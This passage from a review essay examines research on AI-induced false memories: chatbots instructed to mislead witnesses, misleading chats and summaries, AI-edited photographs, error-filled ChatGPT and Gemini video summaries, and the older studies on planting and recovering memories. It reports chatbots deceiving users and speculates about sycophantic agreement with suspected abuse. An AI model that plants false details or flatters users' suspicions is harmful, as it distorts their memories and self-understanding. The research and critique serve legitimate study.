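The percentages are shares of answers, not of people, although the paper sometimes describes 36.4% as the share of people who formed a false memory.

On the same day, asking the questions through a scripted chatbot instead of a survey made no significant difference to the number of false memories. The generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either. It asked the same questions as the scripted chatbot, so the difference must come from its comments. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback from interviewers also increased false memories, but their study did not include a human interviewer. A person who made the same comments might have produced as many false memories as the generative chatbot,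 or more.

The widely quoted result that the chatbot tripled false memories holds only for the first day. After a week, the generative group had 1.8 times as many as the control group and 1.3 times as many as the survey group, down from 1.7. The gaps narrowed because false memories increased in the other groups, not because they decreased in the generative group. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbot-induced false memories are more stable, but the test itself could also explain the pattern. Everyone had answered questions about false details, such as whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so by the second week even the control group had encountered those details once. The generative group may already have accepted most of the false details it was going to accept.

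They also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high after the generative chatbot as in the control group (1.02 compared with 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence score partly counts the false memories a second time. A false memory scores at least 1, so the control group's average can only be below 1 if people without any false memory were scored as zero. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups.

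The researchers tested which traits made people more susceptible. Experience with chatbots seemed to make people less susceptible, while experience with AI in general seemed to make them more so. The researchers offer an explanation, but these opposite results for two closely related measures could easily be due to chance, since the model had seventeen coefficients and only 200 people. Age and education made no significant difference.

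### Honest and misleading versions of the same thing

Nobody in the robbery experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so it can't show how an ordinary conversation about the video would have affected memory. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) included an honest chatbot in *Slip Through the Chat*. They had 180 people read an article and divided them into five groups. One group did nothing further, two read a summary of the article (honest or misleading), and two discussed it with a chatbot (honest or misleading). The misleading chatbot slipped small falsehoods into an otherwise normal discussion.

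The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. It isn't clear why the chatbot had a larger effect. It may have repeated the false details more often than the summary did, or people may have remembered the details better because they had typed replies about them.

People in the misleading groups also remembered less of the article's correct information, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. They were less sure of the correct information they did recall, according to Focus.ua's *Мир Оруэлла стал ближе*, a Ukrainian news report based on a Bloomberg column. In the robbery experiment, by contrast, confidence in true memories did not fall.

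The loss of confidence could matter more than the planted details. A person who trusts their own memory less has more reason to ask the assistant next time, and in the retelling loop that gives the assistant's version another chance to enter their memory. The experiment did not test this. It also tested memory for an article, which is less like real experience than a film of a robbery.

### Photographs that come back changed

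In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at photographs and, after a filler task, saw a second set. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again, another 50 saw AI-edited versions, a third group saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and the last group saw AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. The 24 pictures included weddings, city streets and races, and the edits changed facial expressions or added soldiers or signs of climate change, according to *研究发现：AI 可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

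Videos of edited photographs had the largest effect, producing 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited pictures. People were also 1.19 times as confident in their false memories. Focus.ua reports that the researchers had told people beforehand that they would see AI-generated content. The group that saw the same photographs twice also had some false memories, so ordinary forgetting explains some of the other groups' errors.

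A person who sees a street without soldiers, then the same street with soldiers, has to say which came first, which is a demanding test of source monitoring. Pictures may also not be especially effective at distorting memory. IT之家 describes an experiment in which nearly half of the participants falsely remembered film remakes that nobody had made, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith, but notes that researchers have not found deepfake videos to be consistently better than plain text at creating false memories.

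Several outlets covered the photograph experiment as news in October 2026. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called it a recent study. HuffPost Greece's *Μπορεί η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη να μας δημιουργήσει αναμνήσεις* correctly dates it to the 2025 CHI conference, so the later coverage shouldn't be counted as a second experiment.

Pataranutaporn led the experiments on the robbery, the article and the photographs, and the MIT Media Lab presents them as one series with a consistent pattern. The same results from three separate laboratories would be more convincing, since one group tends to reuse its own materials, scoring and assumptions.

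### An AI summary of a car accident

The most informative experiment comes from outside that group. Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, published *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* as a preprint in September 2026 and presented it as a peer-reviewed paper for an October conference on AI, ethics and society. They wanted to know how checking AI summaries affects people. Some American police departments already use AI to turn body-camera recordings into reports, which an officer usually reviews. One report described an officer turning into a frog because the microphone had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. Any reviewer would catch that error, but Sim and her co-authors were interested in small, believable ones.

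They modelled the experiment on a famous one from 1978, in which Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a red car at a junction and then asked a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. The new experiment used two 25-second animations made in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car comes to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian, who gets up as the driver walks over. The road sign at the corner is a stop sign in one animation and a yield sign in the other.

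Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a 21-sentence video summary written with ChatGPT. The summary named the right sign for half of them, but the researchers had changed it to the wrong one for the other half. To prevent skimming, participants saw one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before clicking on, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*. They then answered a question about the sign, with instructions to rely only on their memory of the video.

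Among people who had read the accurate summary, 83.6% named the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read the misleading one. Techno-Science reports that the analysis included 328 people. Some reports give 331, which Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* describes as the number of volunteers.

Only half the sample read the misleading summary, and 55% of that half got the sign wrong, as did 16% of the people who had just read the right answer. TecnoAndroid therefore overstates the result when it concludes that more than half the sample ended up with an implanted false memory. An accurate summary helps people who have forgotten the sign and a misleading one hurts them, so the gap of 39 percentage points combines both effects, and the harm alone is probably smaller.

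In 1978, a misleading question produced a gap nearly as large, 34 points, without any AI. About 75% of participants chose the right sign after a question that mentioned it correctly, compared with about 41% after a misleading one. Techno-Science sensibly comments that automated summaries are a new way of exploiting a weakness the brain already had.

Some participants read that an AI had written the summary, and others that a professional human transcriber had, though ChatGPT wrote it in both cases. Among people who read the misleading summary, 46.3% of those who believed an AI had written it named the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither people's trust in AI nor how much they used chatbots predicted who was misled.

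News coverage mostly missed the limits of this result. If the misled half divided evenly between the labels, each group had about 82 people, and the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points either way. The AI label could have improved accuracy by as much as 18 points, or reduced it by 12, without the experiment detecting the effect. The label also identified only who wrote the text and included no warning that it might be wrong, so the experiment compared trust in an AI with trust in a professional, and people seem to have trusted both.

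Clubic sees the result as undermining the European Union's AI Act, which relies on human overseers to catch errors in high-risk systems. That's a fair criticism when overseers work from memory, but those who have the video can replay it, so the summary's effect on their memory hardly matters. The woman with the birthday dinner is worse off because she has no recording to check.

### Lost memories and filled gaps

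TecnoAndroid says the summary rewrote people's visual memory of the accident. In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised an objection to claims of this kind that applies equally to the new experiments. They pointed out that a misleading text can change people's answers without erasing their original memory. Someone who never noticed the sign, or had forgotten it before reading the text, will often answer "yield" if they recently read that word, either because they now believe they saw it or because they assume the text is right. Someone who remembers a stop sign may also doubt their memory and go along with the text.

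McCloskey and Zaragoza tested whether misleading information destroys the original memory. In their experiments, people saw a man with a tool, such as a hammer, and later read that he had a screwdriver. The usual test asks them to choose between hammer and screwdriver, but McCloskey and Zaragoza offered hammer and wrench instead. If reading about the screwdriver had destroyed the memory of the hammer, misled people should have done worse on this test too, since they would have had to guess. Over six experiments, they did only slightly worse, with 72% choosing correctly compared with 75% of the people who had not been misled.

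The answer options matter just as much for the road sign, but the press accounts of the experiment don't list them. If the only options were stop and yield, guessing would get 50% right on average, so the misled group's 44.8% would be no better than chance. With four options, guessing would get 25% right, so the misled group's score would show that they still knew something about the sign.

Whether the test has two options or four, the results are compatible with nobody having lost a memory. Suppose 100 people take the test with two options. 28 of them remember the sign, 39 don't and answer with whatever the summary said, and 33 don't and guess. After an accurate summary, the 28, the 39 and half of the guessers are right, which makes about 84. After a misleading summary, only the 28 and half of the guessers are right, which makes about 45. With four options, the totals are the same if 39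 people remember, 39 follow the summary and 22 guess. These groups are invented to fit the results. The results would also fit if most people remembered the sign until the summary displaced that memory, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

TecnoAndroid does cite some evidence against mere forgetting. On control questions about details that the summary left out, such as the time of the accident, people got 96.6% right. This shows they watched the video and remembered it in general, but the sign is a much smaller detail than the time, and people could easily know one and not the other. A better check would follow McCloskey and Zaragoza and ask misled people who saw a stop sign to choose between a stop sign and, for example, a no-entry sign.

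The objection is less damaging to the claim that people form false memories. If a person has forgotten the sign, takes "yield" from the summary and then sincerely believes they saw it, that is a false memory even though the summary didn't erase a true one. The instruction to answer only from memory of the video should have stopped at least some people from knowingly copying the text. A 1990 experiment by Lindsay also provides evidence that such beliefs can be sincere. Lindsay told people before the test that the text they had read contained no correct answers, but some still reported its details as things they had seen when the text was hard to tell apart from the original event.

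The problem takes another form with the robbery video. The video showed no tattoo, so the chatbot had no true detail to replace, but it told witnesses who expressed doubt that police records contradicted them. A witness who then answers 5 out of 7 to a question about a tattoo may be remembering one or may be deferring to the police. The answers held up a week later in a survey with no chatbot present, which is weak evidence that witnesses weren't just being polite, although people also like to be consistent with what they said before.

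If the woman's original memory of the door closing quietly still exists, her father may be able to help her recall it by describing how he closed the door, but if that memory is gone, she can only take his word for it.

### Summaries that nobody tampered with

Sim, Eiger and Kohno put the wrong road sign into the summary themselves. In a separate part of the study, they examined how many errors AI summaries contain when nobody plants any. They had ChatGPT and Gemini (Google's assistant) each summarize both animations five times, with a neutral request to include everything important in at least 300 words. All 20 summaries contained errors.

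The count includes omissions, which were the most serious problem. The researchers had listed 19 central details, and the average summary left out 51.6% of them. "I was struck by how bad the summaries were," Eiger told The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and 18 left out what happened to him afterwards. Some included the false statement that there was no pedestrian.

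ChatGPT and Gemini omitted similar shares of the central details (52.1% and 51.1%) but differed in their other errors. Seven of the ten ChatGPT summaries contained invented details, such as reckless manoeuvres or extra vehicles, compared with five of Gemini's ten. All ten Gemini summaries misstated something important, such as the direction of a turn or the order of events, compared with three of ChatGPT's.

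Two short animations are a small sample, and running a model five times on the same clip is no substitute for testing it on five different clips. Game footage may be harder or easier for these models than real video. People who talk to a chatbot about their own lives usually give it words, which language models summarise much better than they describe video. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would leave out when summarising a conversation about a family dinner.

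The audit and the memory experiment also dealt with different errors. In the experiment, people read a summary with one wrong detail that the researchers had chosen, while the typical fault in the audit was leaving out the collision. Nobody tested whether people who read a summary without the collision later forget it. They probably wouldn't, at least not after a day or two, because the film is about a car knocking a man down. But the brother's apology is more like the pedestrian getting up again, because it comes after the dramatic part and softens it. People might well stop mentioning the apology if every summary they read left it out, though testing that would take months of summaries.

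### Other people as a source of error

People also take false details from each other. Psychologists call it memory conformity when one person's report of an event comes to match what someone else has said about it. In a 2003 experiment by Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan, pairs of people believed they had watched the same film, but each had seen the scene from a different angle, with some details the other could not have seen. After talking it over, 71% reported at least one detail they could only have got from their partner.

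This figure can't be compared with the 36.4% from the robbery experiment to judge whether people or chatbots distort memory more. Gabbert and her colleagues counted people who picked up at least one detail, while Chan and colleagues counted answers. The people in the pairs also didn't intend to mislead anyone, whereas GPT-4's instructions made it mislead people.

An earlier experiment described by Chan and colleagues offers a closer comparison between a social robot and a human partner. The robot gave people wrong information before a test of which words they recognised, and 77% of the words it had falsely supplied appeared as errors in their memories. Its influence was comparable to that of a human partner. In the road-sign experiment, the same false summary was also about as effective when it was attributed to a machine as when it was attributed to a person. The available comparisons therefore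 suggest that AI creates false memories about as effectively as another person does, and give little support to the idea that it is uniquely powerful.

It is still surprising that people would believe a chatbot, which, unlike another witness, wasn't there and couldn't have seen something they missed. But in the experiments, the AI always had an apparent source of information. The police chatbot referred to records and to what other people had noticed, and the summary of the accident was supposedly written from the video. An assistant that hears about a birthday dinner has no such source, and Osler's point about the missing shared past applies in full. People might therefore resist its version more, or they might not think about how it could know, especially if it phrases that version as a summary of what they said.

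Research on ideas rather than events gives the second possibility some support. IT之家 mentions an experiment in which people came up with creative ideas with and without AI help, and a week later had trouble telling which ideas were their own.

### Someone else's event

The experiments with chatbots and AI summaries mostly used falsehoods that researchers had written or asked for. This is a reasonable way to test whether a false detail can stick, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary assistant supplies one. Some newer work is closer to real use. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read about a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, studied how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (2026), Zhou, Gong and colleagues let people use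 GPT as they wrote their own statements about a robbery video.

The delays are also short. The robbery experiment followed people for a week, and the road-sign experiment left a day or two between the video and the summary, so we can't learn much from either about decades-old memories.

The largest gap in these experiments is that the events they tested did not happen to the participants. Participants had no reason to care whether the robbers came by car, and no relative would correct them if they said so. Loftus, who worked on the robbery and article experiments, sees the same gap in research on fake images. She told Longreads (2026) that most of it, including her own with the MIT Media Lab, concerns memories of other people or events. When the magazine asked her about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which can show people doing things they never did, she said that seeing such images could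 contaminate a person's memory of their own life.

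## Experiments that plant false memories of a person's own past

Thirty years ago, psychologists were planting false childhood memories in participants, using human interviewers and help from the participants' families. Their experiments show that suggestion can sometimes lead a person to remember an entire event that never happened. Researchers still disagree about how often suggestion does this, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as a memory.

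### Lost in a shopping mall

*The Formation of False Memories* (Loftus and Pickrell, 1995) describes a 14-year-old boy, Chris, whose older brother helped to write a false story about him. It said that Chris, at five, had got lost in a shopping mall in Spokane, Washington, and that an elderly man had rescued him. Chris read it along with accounts of three real events, and wrote about all four every day for five days. A few weeks later, he said he remembered the man's blue flannel shirt, glasses and balding head. He rated the memory 8 out of 11 for clarity, higher than two of the three real ones. When the researchers told him that one of the four events was false, he guessed that it was one of the real ones.

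Loftus and Pickrell then tried a similar procedure on 24 people aged 18 to 53:

1. A parent, sibling or other relative described three real events from when the participant was four to six years old, leaving out family legends and traumas. The relative also said where the family used to shop and who went along, and confirmed that the participant had not got lost in a mall at about five.
2. The researchers used these details to write a false story. In every version the child was lost for a long time, cried, got help from an elderly woman and rejoined the family.
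3. The participant received a booklet containing all four stories, with the false one always third, and believed that the relative had supplied them all. Under each story they wrote what they remembered, or "I do not remember this".
4. One to two weeks later, an interviewer asked for everything they could recall, offering fragments of the stories as cues and pressing for details in a friendly way. The interviewer encouraged them to keep thinking about the events but not to discuss them with the relative.
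5. After another week or two, a second interview followed the same pattern. The researchers then revealed the deception and asked which story was false.

Seven of the 24 participants reported remembering some or all of the false event as soon as they read the booklet. One changed her mind at the first interview, and the other six (25%) continued to report the memory. Nobody else reported remembering the event later, so the interviews apparently created none of these memories. A single paragraph that seemed to come from a relative was enough to persuade those who accepted the story.

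The participants' false memories were fainter than Chris's. At the second interview, the five people with complete ratings gave the false memory an average clarity of 3.6 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for their true memories. Nineteen of the 24 participants correctly picked out the false story, although some did so by elimination. One woman chose the mall because she knew the other three events had happened, but she still said she totally remembered walking around the dressing rooms. Loftus and Pickrell claimed only an "existence proof" that such memories can occur, and did not say how many people are susceptible.

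### A larger replication

In *Lost in the mall again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants, after publishing their analysis plan. They interviewed people by video call and set the story in local shops. One participant read that she had run ahead to the sweets aisle of Dunnes Stores in Charleville and lost her mother.

Two coders read each account and classed it as a full memory, a partial memory or no memory. A full memory meant the person substantially remembered the event. A partial memory had to include some remembered element, however minor, and speculation alone did not count. By this standard, 15% of participants had a false memory after reading the booklet, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second.

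Here the interviews do seem to have added memories. Murphy and colleagues suggest this happened because they had trained their interviewers to encourage people to imagine and speculate. But reports of real events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so repeated questioning made people more willing to report both real and false memories.

The 35% comes to 43 people, of whom ten had a full memory and 33 a partial one. At the end of the second interview, before revealing the deception, the interviewers asked participants directly whether they remembered the event, and 17 people (14%) said yes. Eight of them had already reported a memory in the booklet, so only nine of the 105 people who began without a memory later said they had one.

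The team also showed extracts from the second interviews to about a thousand people acting as jurors. When the speaker had claimed to remember getting lost, the jurors judged that it had really happened 70% of the time. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the false memories looked convincing to outsiders. But the jurors also judged the event real 58% of the time when the speaker neither remembered it nor believed in it. Nobody had warned them that some events were false, and the interviewer in the transcripts talked about the event as fact, so the jurors may mostly have been believing the interviewer.

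### The dispute over the count

In *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), two British psychologists, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, reanalysed the data and transcripts that Murphy's team had published. They divided the story into six core elements: the child was about five, was lost for a long time, cried, was in the shop named, met an older woman who helped, and rejoined the family. None of the participants remembered all six.

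Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025) report in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* that the people whom Murphy's coders had credited with a false memory explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 core elements. Being lost is the central event of the story, yet 20% of those with a "full" memory did not explicitly recall it, and Andrews and Brewin put the share at 60% for those with a "partial" one. Across both groups, about half of the 43 people did not explicitly recall being lost.

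Andrews and Brewin also found that about half of the 43 described a real experience resembling the false one, such as getting lost in a different shop. One participant said that getting lost in the shop "was a regular occurrence". This is plausible, since Murphy's team turned away 63 other people whose relatives said they might once have got lost in a shopping centre. Royal Holloway's press statement, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, simplifies the finding when it says that half had been lost before, because the count also includes similar experiences that did not involve getting lost.

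Andrews and Brewin then excluded people with possibly true experiences, required a minimum of core details, and took into account whether people themselves said they remembered. Five participants were left. The same 123 people therefore produce very different rates:

| Who counts | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| People who said they remembered the event or believed it had happened | 66% |
| People whom the coders judged to have a full or partial memory | 35% |
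| People who said they remembered it | 14% |
| People whom the coders judged to have a full memory | 8% |
| People left after Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | 4% |

Loftus, Wade, Otgaar and two colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that people reconstruct memories, so a false one will contain pieces of true memories, general knowledge and guesswork. They add that even a low rate can matter in practice. Murphy and her co-author Ciara Greene published a separate reply, *Who Got Lost in the Mall?* (2025), on how hard it is to count and classify false memories.

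The point about reconstruction is a good one, because someone who once got lost in a toy shop can still form a false memory of getting lost in Dunnes Stores, perhaps with the toy shop's shelves in it. The 4% figure excludes that person. Andrews and Brewin themselves say that participants clearly distinguished their real experiences from the suggested one. If so, a real experience doesn't explain away anything a participant also claimed to remember of the suggested event.

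But the reply doesn't justify the 35% figure, because a person who recalls one detail and says they don't remember the event hardly has a recollection they take to be true. The fairest single figure is probably the 14% who said they remembered it, though that could still be off. Three participants reported a memory in the booklet, kept it throughout, and still claimed it after learning about the deception, and Murphy and colleagues accept that they may really have got lost.

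Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was sometimes low in both analyses. Researchers measure this agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and they usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. The lowest values were 0.60 for Murphy's team and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin, so both 35% and 4% are rough estimates.

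### Believing and remembering

Beyond the 14% who said they remembered getting lost, another 52% said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. People can accept an event as a fact about their past without remembering it, as they do with their own birth. When they remember an event, some of it seems to come back to them, such as the woman's grey hair or the fear of being left behind.

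In *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, Drouin, Ross and Cornelius (2025) describe a model in which a false memory develops in steps. The person has to find the event plausible, then believe that it probably happened, and then mistake the thoughts and images that come to mind for memories of it, which is a failure of source monitoring. Many people don't reach the last step, and counting them as having false memories overstates the rate.

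In a well-known experiment, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of students in their main condition developed false memories of committing a crime as teenagers. That figure seems to include false beliefs as well as false memories. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) argued that researchers should report the two separately, and when they recoded the data that way, the rate of false memories fell to between 26% and 30%. A combined analysis of eight implantation studies found a similar rate of about 30%, with a further 23% of participants accepting the suggestion to some degree without forming a memory.

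The difference between believing and remembering matters in court, because a witness who believes something only because her mother said so has no memory of her own to testify about. For a self-narrative, belief may be enough. A woman can say that she was the kind of child people forgot about, and give the shopping centre episode as proof, without remembering any of it. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Bernstein and others in which merely believing in a good or bad childhood experience with a food changed what people intended to eat. Counting only false memories could therefore understate how much a suggestion changes someone's story.

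On the other hand, a belief that is based on a mother's word should be easy to give up once she takes it back. This may be one reason 85% of participants in the replication picked out the mall story when they learned that one of the four stories was false.

### Suggestive therapy and recovered memories

Psychologists developed the mall experiment during a bitter argument about therapy that is often called the "memory wars". Some therapists believed that people repress traumatic memories, which stay out of awareness but still cause symptoms such as depression. They treated clients by trying to bring these memories back. *False memories in forensic psychology* lists their methods, which included direct questions about the supposed trauma, hypnosis, and guided imagery, in which clients picture what might have happened. Therapists repeated these sessions for weeks or even years.

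Loftus (1997), in *Creating False Memories*, describes what happened to Nadean Cool, a nurse's aide in Wisconsin. In 1986 she went to a psychiatrist after a traumatic event in her daughter's life. He used hypnosis and other suggestive techniques to look for buried memories of abuse. She came to believe that she had belonged to a satanic cult and had more than 120 personalities, which he told her came from severe childhood abuse. She later decided that the memories were false and sued, and the case settled in 1997 for $2.4 million.

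An expert's expectation contributes a good deal to the false memory in such a case. If the therapist has already decided that hidden abuse explains the client's present trouble, the only question left is what kind. The client then produces the details through guided imagery. Loftus quotes a popular book that advised readers to imagine having suffered sexual abuse, without worrying about accuracy, and to ask themselves where they were and who was with them.

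Loftus and her co-workers tested the effect of imagining on its own. People rated how likely it was that various events had happened to them as children, and two weeks later they imagined some of those events, such as tripping and breaking a window with their hand. When they rated the list again, 24% of those who had imagined breaking the window were more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who had not. A single short exercise produced this modest change in belief.

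Another experiment, by Nicholas Spanos and colleagues at Carleton University, combined imagery with an expert explanation. The researchers led participants to believe that they had well-coordinated eye movements, probably because the hospital where they were born had hung coloured mobiles over the cots. They then used hypnosis to take some participants back to the day after their birth, and encouraged the others to imagine that day. Of those who were not hypnotised, 56% remembered the mobile. These memories were almost certainly false, because the infant brain is too immature to form them. Of all the participants who reported memories of infancy, 49% felt the memories were real and 16% called them fantasies. As in recovered-memory therapy, an authority told people that a current trait was evidence of a forgotten event.

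Loftus cites surveys on how common these methods were. In them, 11% of clinical psychologists said they told clients to "let the imagination run wild", and 22% said they told clients to give it "free rein". These figures are nearly thirty years old, and they measure only what therapists said to clients, so they can't show how many people left therapy with a false memory.

The argument over recovered memories continues. According to Drouin and colleagues, most memory researchers doubt that people often repress trauma, while clinicians and the public are more inclined to believe it. In *Return of the Repressed*, Otgaar and colleagues (2019) describe two camps that each think the matter is settled, one because it believes the sceptics won and the other because it sees better evidence now that trauma can cause dissociation, in which a person becomes cut off from the memory of an experience.

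Independent evidence has also supported some recovered memories. Loftus herself writes that experiments on false memories do not disprove memories of trauma that surface after many years. *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* treats a memory of an event that never happened as one possibility among several, typically caused by a third party's suggestion. So it helps to know how a memory came back. There is good reason to doubt one that surfaced after months of guided imagery, but no such reason if it returned when the person walked past their old school.

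Critics also object that getting lost in a shop is a poor stand-in for abuse. It is a common event, and even people who have never got lost know from stories how it goes. Szojka and colleagues cite an experiment in which children were far more likely to accept a false story about getting lost in a mall than one about receiving an enema, although most accepted neither. Researchers have also planted memories of less ordinary events in adults. Drouin and colleagues report that about a quarter of 51 students came to remember invented mishaps such as spilling punch on a bride's parents, and that half of 20 students came to remember a hot-air balloon ride they had never taken after seeing a childhood photograph doctored to show them in the balloon.

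Szojka and colleagues worry more about abuse that goes unreported. They cite an estimate that half of the victims in substantiated cases at first deny the abuse when asked. An assistant that lectured people on suggestibility whenever they recalled something late could therefore also do harm, by talking them out of true memories.

### A chatbot in place of the interviewer

A limited search found no study that used a chatbot to try to plant a false memory of a whole event from a person's own past. The closest is the robbery experiment by Chan and colleagues, which dealt only with small details of a stranger's crime.

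The search also found no systematic test of whether chatbots endorse repressed memories or ask suggestive questions about trauma. In December 2025 a blogger asked ChatGPT about the evidence for repressed memories and posted the reply as *On a knife-edge (part 1)* (2025). ChatGPT answered that there was no good evidence for them in the strong, classical sense, but solid evidence for ordinary forgetting, fragmented memories and later reinterpretation. Most memory researchers would probably accept that. But this is only one reply to a neutral question. If a user describes panic attacks and asks what their father might have done, a sycophantic system may agree with whatever they already suspect.

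Chatbots share several features with the procedures human experimenters used. Loftus and Pickrell's participants recalled the mall three times in a few weeks, while a chatbot's user can go back over their childhood every night for a year. A chatbot can guide someone through picturing a scene, and an image generator can produce something like the balloon photograph in seconds. A chatbot can also have authority, since someone who thinks it has read all of psychology may take its guess about the cause of their symptoms as a diagnosis.

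A chatbot usually has no relative to vouch for the event. The relative's supposed word seems to have been decisive in the 1995 mall study, where every lasting false memory appeared with the booklet. If a chatbot told its user that they had got lost in a shop at the age of five, the user would naturally ask how it knew. The lack of a relative is probably the best reason to doubt that the mall results apply to chatbots. It isn't conclusive, because Spanos's procedure relied on an explanation and an imagination exercise, and a chatbot can provide both.

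A chatbot's stored memory could also take the relative's place. If a chatbot wrongly noted that a user's mother once left her behind in a shop, it might tell the user months later that she had mentioned this herself. The user might well trust that more than a stranger's claim, though no experiment has tested this.

An ordinary chatbot also has no false story to plant, but it may not need one. The woman whose brother left the birthday dinner has accepted that he fits a pattern of abandonment, and she asks the chatbot where the pattern began. It invites her to picture the earliest time somebody left her. She thinks of an afternoon in a shop when she was small and couldn't find her mother. The chatbot supplied only the expectation that there was such an event. The afternoon may well be real, and her mother might be able to tell her whether it happened.

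Researchers could test this fairly directly. They would collect real events from relatives, as Murphy's team did, and check which events had not happened. Some participants would then discuss their childhood with a chatbot that suggests a false event, others with a human interviewer who suggests the same event, and others with a chatbot that suggests nothing. The chatbot or interviewer would attribute the false event to a relative in some versions but not in others. Before revealing the deception, the researchers would ask participants separately whether they believed the event had happened and whether they remembered it. Most participants and relatives in the Irish replication did not object to the deception, so the experiment may be ethically acceptable, at least for an event as mild as getting lost in a shop.

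## Experiments on reframing and the meaning of experiences

People can misremember how they felt even when they remember every event correctly. When they change their opinion of someone, that alone may change how much they remember having loved that person.

### Remembered love for a mother

In *Changing Current Appraisals of Mothers Leads to Changes in Childhood Memories* (2019), Patihis, Cruz and Herrera tested this with writing exercises, without AI. They started from appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from judgements, or appraisals, of how a person or event affects one's goals. Someone who thinks a colleague is blocking their promotion feels angry, and the anger fades if they learn the colleague had no say in it.

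In 1997 the psychologist Levine extended this theory to memory. She proposed that as the memory of a feeling fades, people fill it in from what they think now. She had asked supporters of Ross Perot how they felt when he withdrew from the 1992 US presidential race, and after the election she asked what they remembered feeling. Supporters who had turned against him and then come back remembered less anger than they had reported at the time. But these people had changed their minds about Perot on their own, so something else about them might explain the pattern.

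Patihis and colleagues deliberately changed people's opinions. They recruited 301 adults online and randomly divided them into four groups. One group answered five prompts about their mother's good qualities, for example by describing recent occasions when she had shown warmth. Another group described recent occasions when she had failed to show warmth, generosity or competence. A third group wrote about the same failings in a teacher, and the last group wrote nothing. Everyone then rated their mother as she is now and answered questions about how often and how strongly they had loved her in first, sixth and ninth grade, when they were about 6, 11 and 14.

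People who had written about their mother's good qualities had a much higher current opinion of her than those who had written about her failings, by 1.08 standard deviations (*d* = 1.08). The effect on remembered love was smaller, with a *d* of 0.50 for first grade, 0.41 for sixth and 0.36 for ninth. A *d* of 0.50 means that the average person in the first group remembered more love than about 69% of the second group. The changed opinion explained much more of the effect on remembered love than mood did.

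Participants were randomly assigned what to write about, so the two groups had probably loved their mothers about equally as children. If so, at least one group now misremembered that love, although nobody can say which. The people who wrote about warmth may have been recalling love they had half forgotten.

Four weeks later, the difference in remembered love was still significant for first grade but not for sixth or ninth. Just before the final questions, the researchers gave everyone the prompts about good qualities so that nobody would finish the study thinking badly of their mother. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the prompts may have reduced differences that would otherwise have remained after four weeks.

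The first experiment also didn't measure love before the writing, so the groups might have differed from the start. In a second experiment, 302 new participants answered the questions about love first. Eight weeks later, 202 of them returned and wrote about either good or bad qualities. The effect appeared again, with a *d* of 0.26 for first grade, 0.31 for sixth and 0.36 for ninth. After another eight weeks, the differences were about 0.2 and no longer statistically significant. A difference that small is hard to detect in about 200 people, so the effect may have disappeared or only shrunk.

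In the second experiment, participants also had to recall how much they had loved their mother eight weeks earlier, when they filled in the first questionnaire. The researchers compared these answers with the original ratings and found that people's memories had shifted in the direction of whatever they had just written. This is the best evidence in the paper that changing an opinion can distort the memory of a feeling, because memories of how much love someone felt at age six can't be checked against a record.

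Participants in these experiments wrote about real events and read nothing false. The prompts only determined which events they thought about. In pilot studies, the team also gave people paragraphs to read, but these barely changed their opinions. Having people produce their own examples worked better. If a chatbot asks the woman from the birthday dinner when else her brother has let the family down, its question is similar to the prompts about a mother's failings. She would supply the evidence herself, and all of it could be true. No experiment has tested whether a chatbot's questions have the same effect on remembered feelings.

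A follow-up paper, *Reappraising a parent can occur with non-suggestive questions*, examined other emotions in what appears to be the same data, so it isn't an independent replication. In an article for the University of Portsmouth, one of the researchers reports that the writing also changed how much happiness people remembered from childhood. The researcher warns that years of therapy could have a larger effect than one short exercise, and that clients should know this. That is plausible, but the experiments can't show it because they used a single session, and its effects had at least partly faded within two months. Patihis and colleagues also accept that a change can be an improvement. If someone judges a parent too harshly, thinking better of that parent may bring back accurate memories of affection.

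### How a language model reframes a thought

Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one thinks about a situation in order to change how one feels about it. Therapists teach a structured version called cognitive restructuring, which has three basic steps:

1. Identify the thought. A friend cancels dinner, and a man writes down: "She's sick of me."
2. Name the distortion. Here it is "mind reading", which means treating a guess about someone else's thoughts as a fact.
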